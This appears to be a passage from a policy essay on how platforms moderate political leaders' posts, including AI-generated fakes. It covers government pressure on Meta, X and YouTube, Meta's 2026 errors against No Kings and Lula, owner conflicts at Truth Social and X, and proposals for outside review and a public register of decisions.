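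| Company | Date of settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million |
| X | February 2025 | About $10 million |
| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million |

The settlements totaled about $59.5 million. Most of Meta's payment was for Trump's presidential library, and most of YouTube's was for a new White House ballroom. Companies often settle weak cases to avoid legal costs and distraction, so the payments do not prove that these companies acted out of fear. But Trump now ran the government that regulated them, and any company considering another suspension would know that suspending him had led to these payments.

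Other evidence of pressure is more direct. In 2024 Trump threatened life in prison for Zuckerberg if Zuckerberg interfered in the election. When a reporter asked in January 2025 whether Meta had changed its content rules because of his threats, Trump answered, "Probably." In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, opened an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology companies.

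In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that Meta complied, and that it had given $1 million to Trump's second inauguration and $5 million to the ballroom.

US law gives companies some protection from government pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A platform could sue on that basis if the White House threatened it for labeling a president's video. But it would have to prove the threat and be willing to fight an administration whose goodwill it needed on other matters.

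The United States has also pressured countries that regulate American platforms. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing both Bolsonaro's prosecution and Brazilian courts' "censorship orders" to US companies. His administration then sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who issued many of those orders, and lifted the sanctions in December. That month the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. Weeks later the State Department imposed entry bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law.

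None of these measures concerned a rule on leaders' AI videos. But they make it riskier to enforce such a rule against Trump, because a European regulator would have to consider trade and diplomatic relations as well as the DSA.

Governments in smaller markets can retaliate by cutting off access. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months in 2021 and 2022 after the company deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists. A West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. Cambodia barred members of the Oversight Board from the country after the board ruled against Hun Sen in 2023. But losing a small market does a company less harm than losing the American one would.

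### Errors before the elections of 2026

Two errors by Meta show why outsiders struggle to tell bias from incompetence. The main Instagram account of the No Kings movement went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, 2026, during nationwide protests against Trump. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reported the outage the same day. The account returned after about 90 minutes, but the organizers could not post until after 5 p.m. Many of the day's events were meant to prepare voters for the midterms.

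Meta apologized and said that automated systems had reacted to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The organizers said they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta's spokesperson then gave another reason, saying that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags at a sharply rising rate. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question.

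*Lula Campaign Ads* (Cruz, 2026) reports that Meta blocked Brazilian president Lula's ad account on September 23. The first round of the election was near, and paid online campaign ads were due to end on October 1. Meta restored the account the day it was blocked but had not explained the block two days later, according to *Meta desabilitou anúncios do perfil de Lula no Facebook* (Pordeus León, 2026). The campaign appealed and later took legal action.

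On October 15 a Brazilian court ordered Meta to stop limiting the reach of Lula's accounts. Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly blocked his ads and miscounted views, according to Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula*. Meta said the ad shutdown lasted one hour, blamed technical problems and denied political bias. The Oversight Board instead attributed the restriction on his ad accounts to Meta enforcing its fraud rules too aggressively.

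Lula is a critic of Trump, and his opponent in the runoff, Flávio Bolsonaro, was Trump's preferred candidate. Legum placed both cases in a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, including the suspension of Albanian groups that opposed a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The series is a reason to investigate, but it includes only errors against one side, so readers cannot tell from it whether Meta makes just as many against the other.

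There is also evidence of general incompetence at Meta. In August 2026 Amnesty International found that Meta had failed to block most of 15 AI-generated ads containing disinformation about Brazil's election. The campaign group Eko then reported that Meta had approved 87% of the group's test ads, some of which depicted execution-style threats against lawmakers. The introduction to *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026) contrasts these tests with the block on Lula a week later. Approving fake threats while blocking a president's legitimate ads may simply reflect poor controls.

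Better statistics could help settle the question. After Brazil's 2022 vote, the Oversight Board asked Meta to create a framework for evaluating its election work. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still published totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of how well its enforcement worked. To test for bias, researchers would need error rates for comparable accounts on each side and the time Meta took to correct each mistake.

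### When a leader or officeholder owns the platform

Truth Social's parent company exists because of Trump, so the site does not face the usual conflict between a company and a president. In 2025 Trump held his stake in the parent company through a trust controlled by his eldest son, who also sat on the board. A moderator who removed the Kharg video would have been acting against the family that controlled the business. The site's terms give the company discretion to remove almost anything, but they do not protect an employee who uses that discretion against Trump.

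US law does little to fill the gap. The First Amendment and Section 230 protect both Truth Social's decision to host the video and Facebook's decision to remove a copy. A president's large ownership stake in Truth Social does not automatically make the site part of the government. Under the reasoning in *Lindke*, someone it banned would probably have to show that the ban involved the use of government authority.

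App stores have some power over such a platform. Google kept Truth Social out of its Android app store for months in 2022 because it considered the site's moderation inadequate. It approved the app that October, after the site agreed to enforce rules against content such as incitement to violence. But Google could not easily use this power against a single post, and it also needs the president's goodwill. In October 2025, Apple removed an app for reporting the location of immigration agents after the Justice Department demanded it.

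Elon Musk had a different conflict of interest. From January to May 2025, while he owned X, he worked for Trump as a special government employee and led an effort to cut federal spending. During that period, X agreed to pay Trump under their settlement. X's public-interest exception covers people in appointed leadership positions, which could have included Musk. Staff would then have had to decide whether a post by their employer broke the rules and, if so, whether to exempt it.

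An owner's interests can influence a platform even when the owner holds no office. According to Legum, X banned all advertising in 2026 for *Musk*, a documentary critical of its owner, Elon Musk. TikTok also permanently barred the film's distributor from advertising it. TikTok prohibits ads about current public officials, but Musk was no longer one. X has a legal right to refuse the ads, so the law cannot ensure that it treats its owner's allies and critics alike.

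### Who else could decide

One response is to take the decision away from people who depend on the leader's goodwill. The Oversight Board is the most developed example. The DSA also lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company, and Brazil relies heavily on its courts. ARTICLE 19 has proposed social media councils, voluntary bodies in which journalists, civil society groups and companies would jointly oversee moderation in a country.

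| Decision-maker | Power over the platform | Main weakness for leaders' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Binding on individual posts; advisory on rules | Covers only Meta and often rules months later |
| EU dispute bodies | Decisions not binding | Depend on a user bringing a dispute |
| Social media council | Depends on what companies agree to | A leader-owned platform can refuse to join |
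| Government ministry | Binding orders where the law allows | May protect its own leader and target opponents |
| Electoral court | Binding orders and penalties on candidates | Needs real independence and mainly covers elections |

The Oversight Board and an electoral court come closest to satisfying both people who distrust companies and people who distrust governments, but neither is always fast enough. The Board ruled on the Haifa video almost nine months after it appeared. A court can act within hours during an election, but it may have no role when a president posts a fake air strike between elections.

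A practical approach would be for platform staff to make the immediate decision and an outside body to review it later. Staff could label a suspected fake or temporarily limit its reach under published criteria. The outside reviewers could uphold or reverse the decision within a few days, before it became routine. To resist pressure, the reviewers would need fixed terms and funding that neither the company nor the government could withdraw after an unwelcome ruling.

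Publishing decisions would help even without a new body. The DSA already requires platforms to send their reasons for restricting content to a public database. But the entries omit personal data, so researchers generally cannot use them to compare how a platform treated a president and an opposition leader. The entries also cover only restrictions, so they would not include a decision to leave a violating post up because of an exemption.

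A separate register for official accounts could close this gap with little loss of privacy, since the posts are public acts by people in office. Each entry would need to list the post, the rule it broke, the action taken, the time and the reason. It should also record any contact from a government, which would have answered Legum's question about No Kings. A company that had to put its explanation in writing would find it harder to change it later.

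Publishing a register also has risks. It could preserve threats against private people, so some entries would need to describe a post without reproducing it. Leaders could cite every entry as proof of persecution. Truth Social would have no reason to join voluntarily, but Meta, X, YouTube and TikTok could still record how they handled copies of Donald Trump's Truth Social posts.
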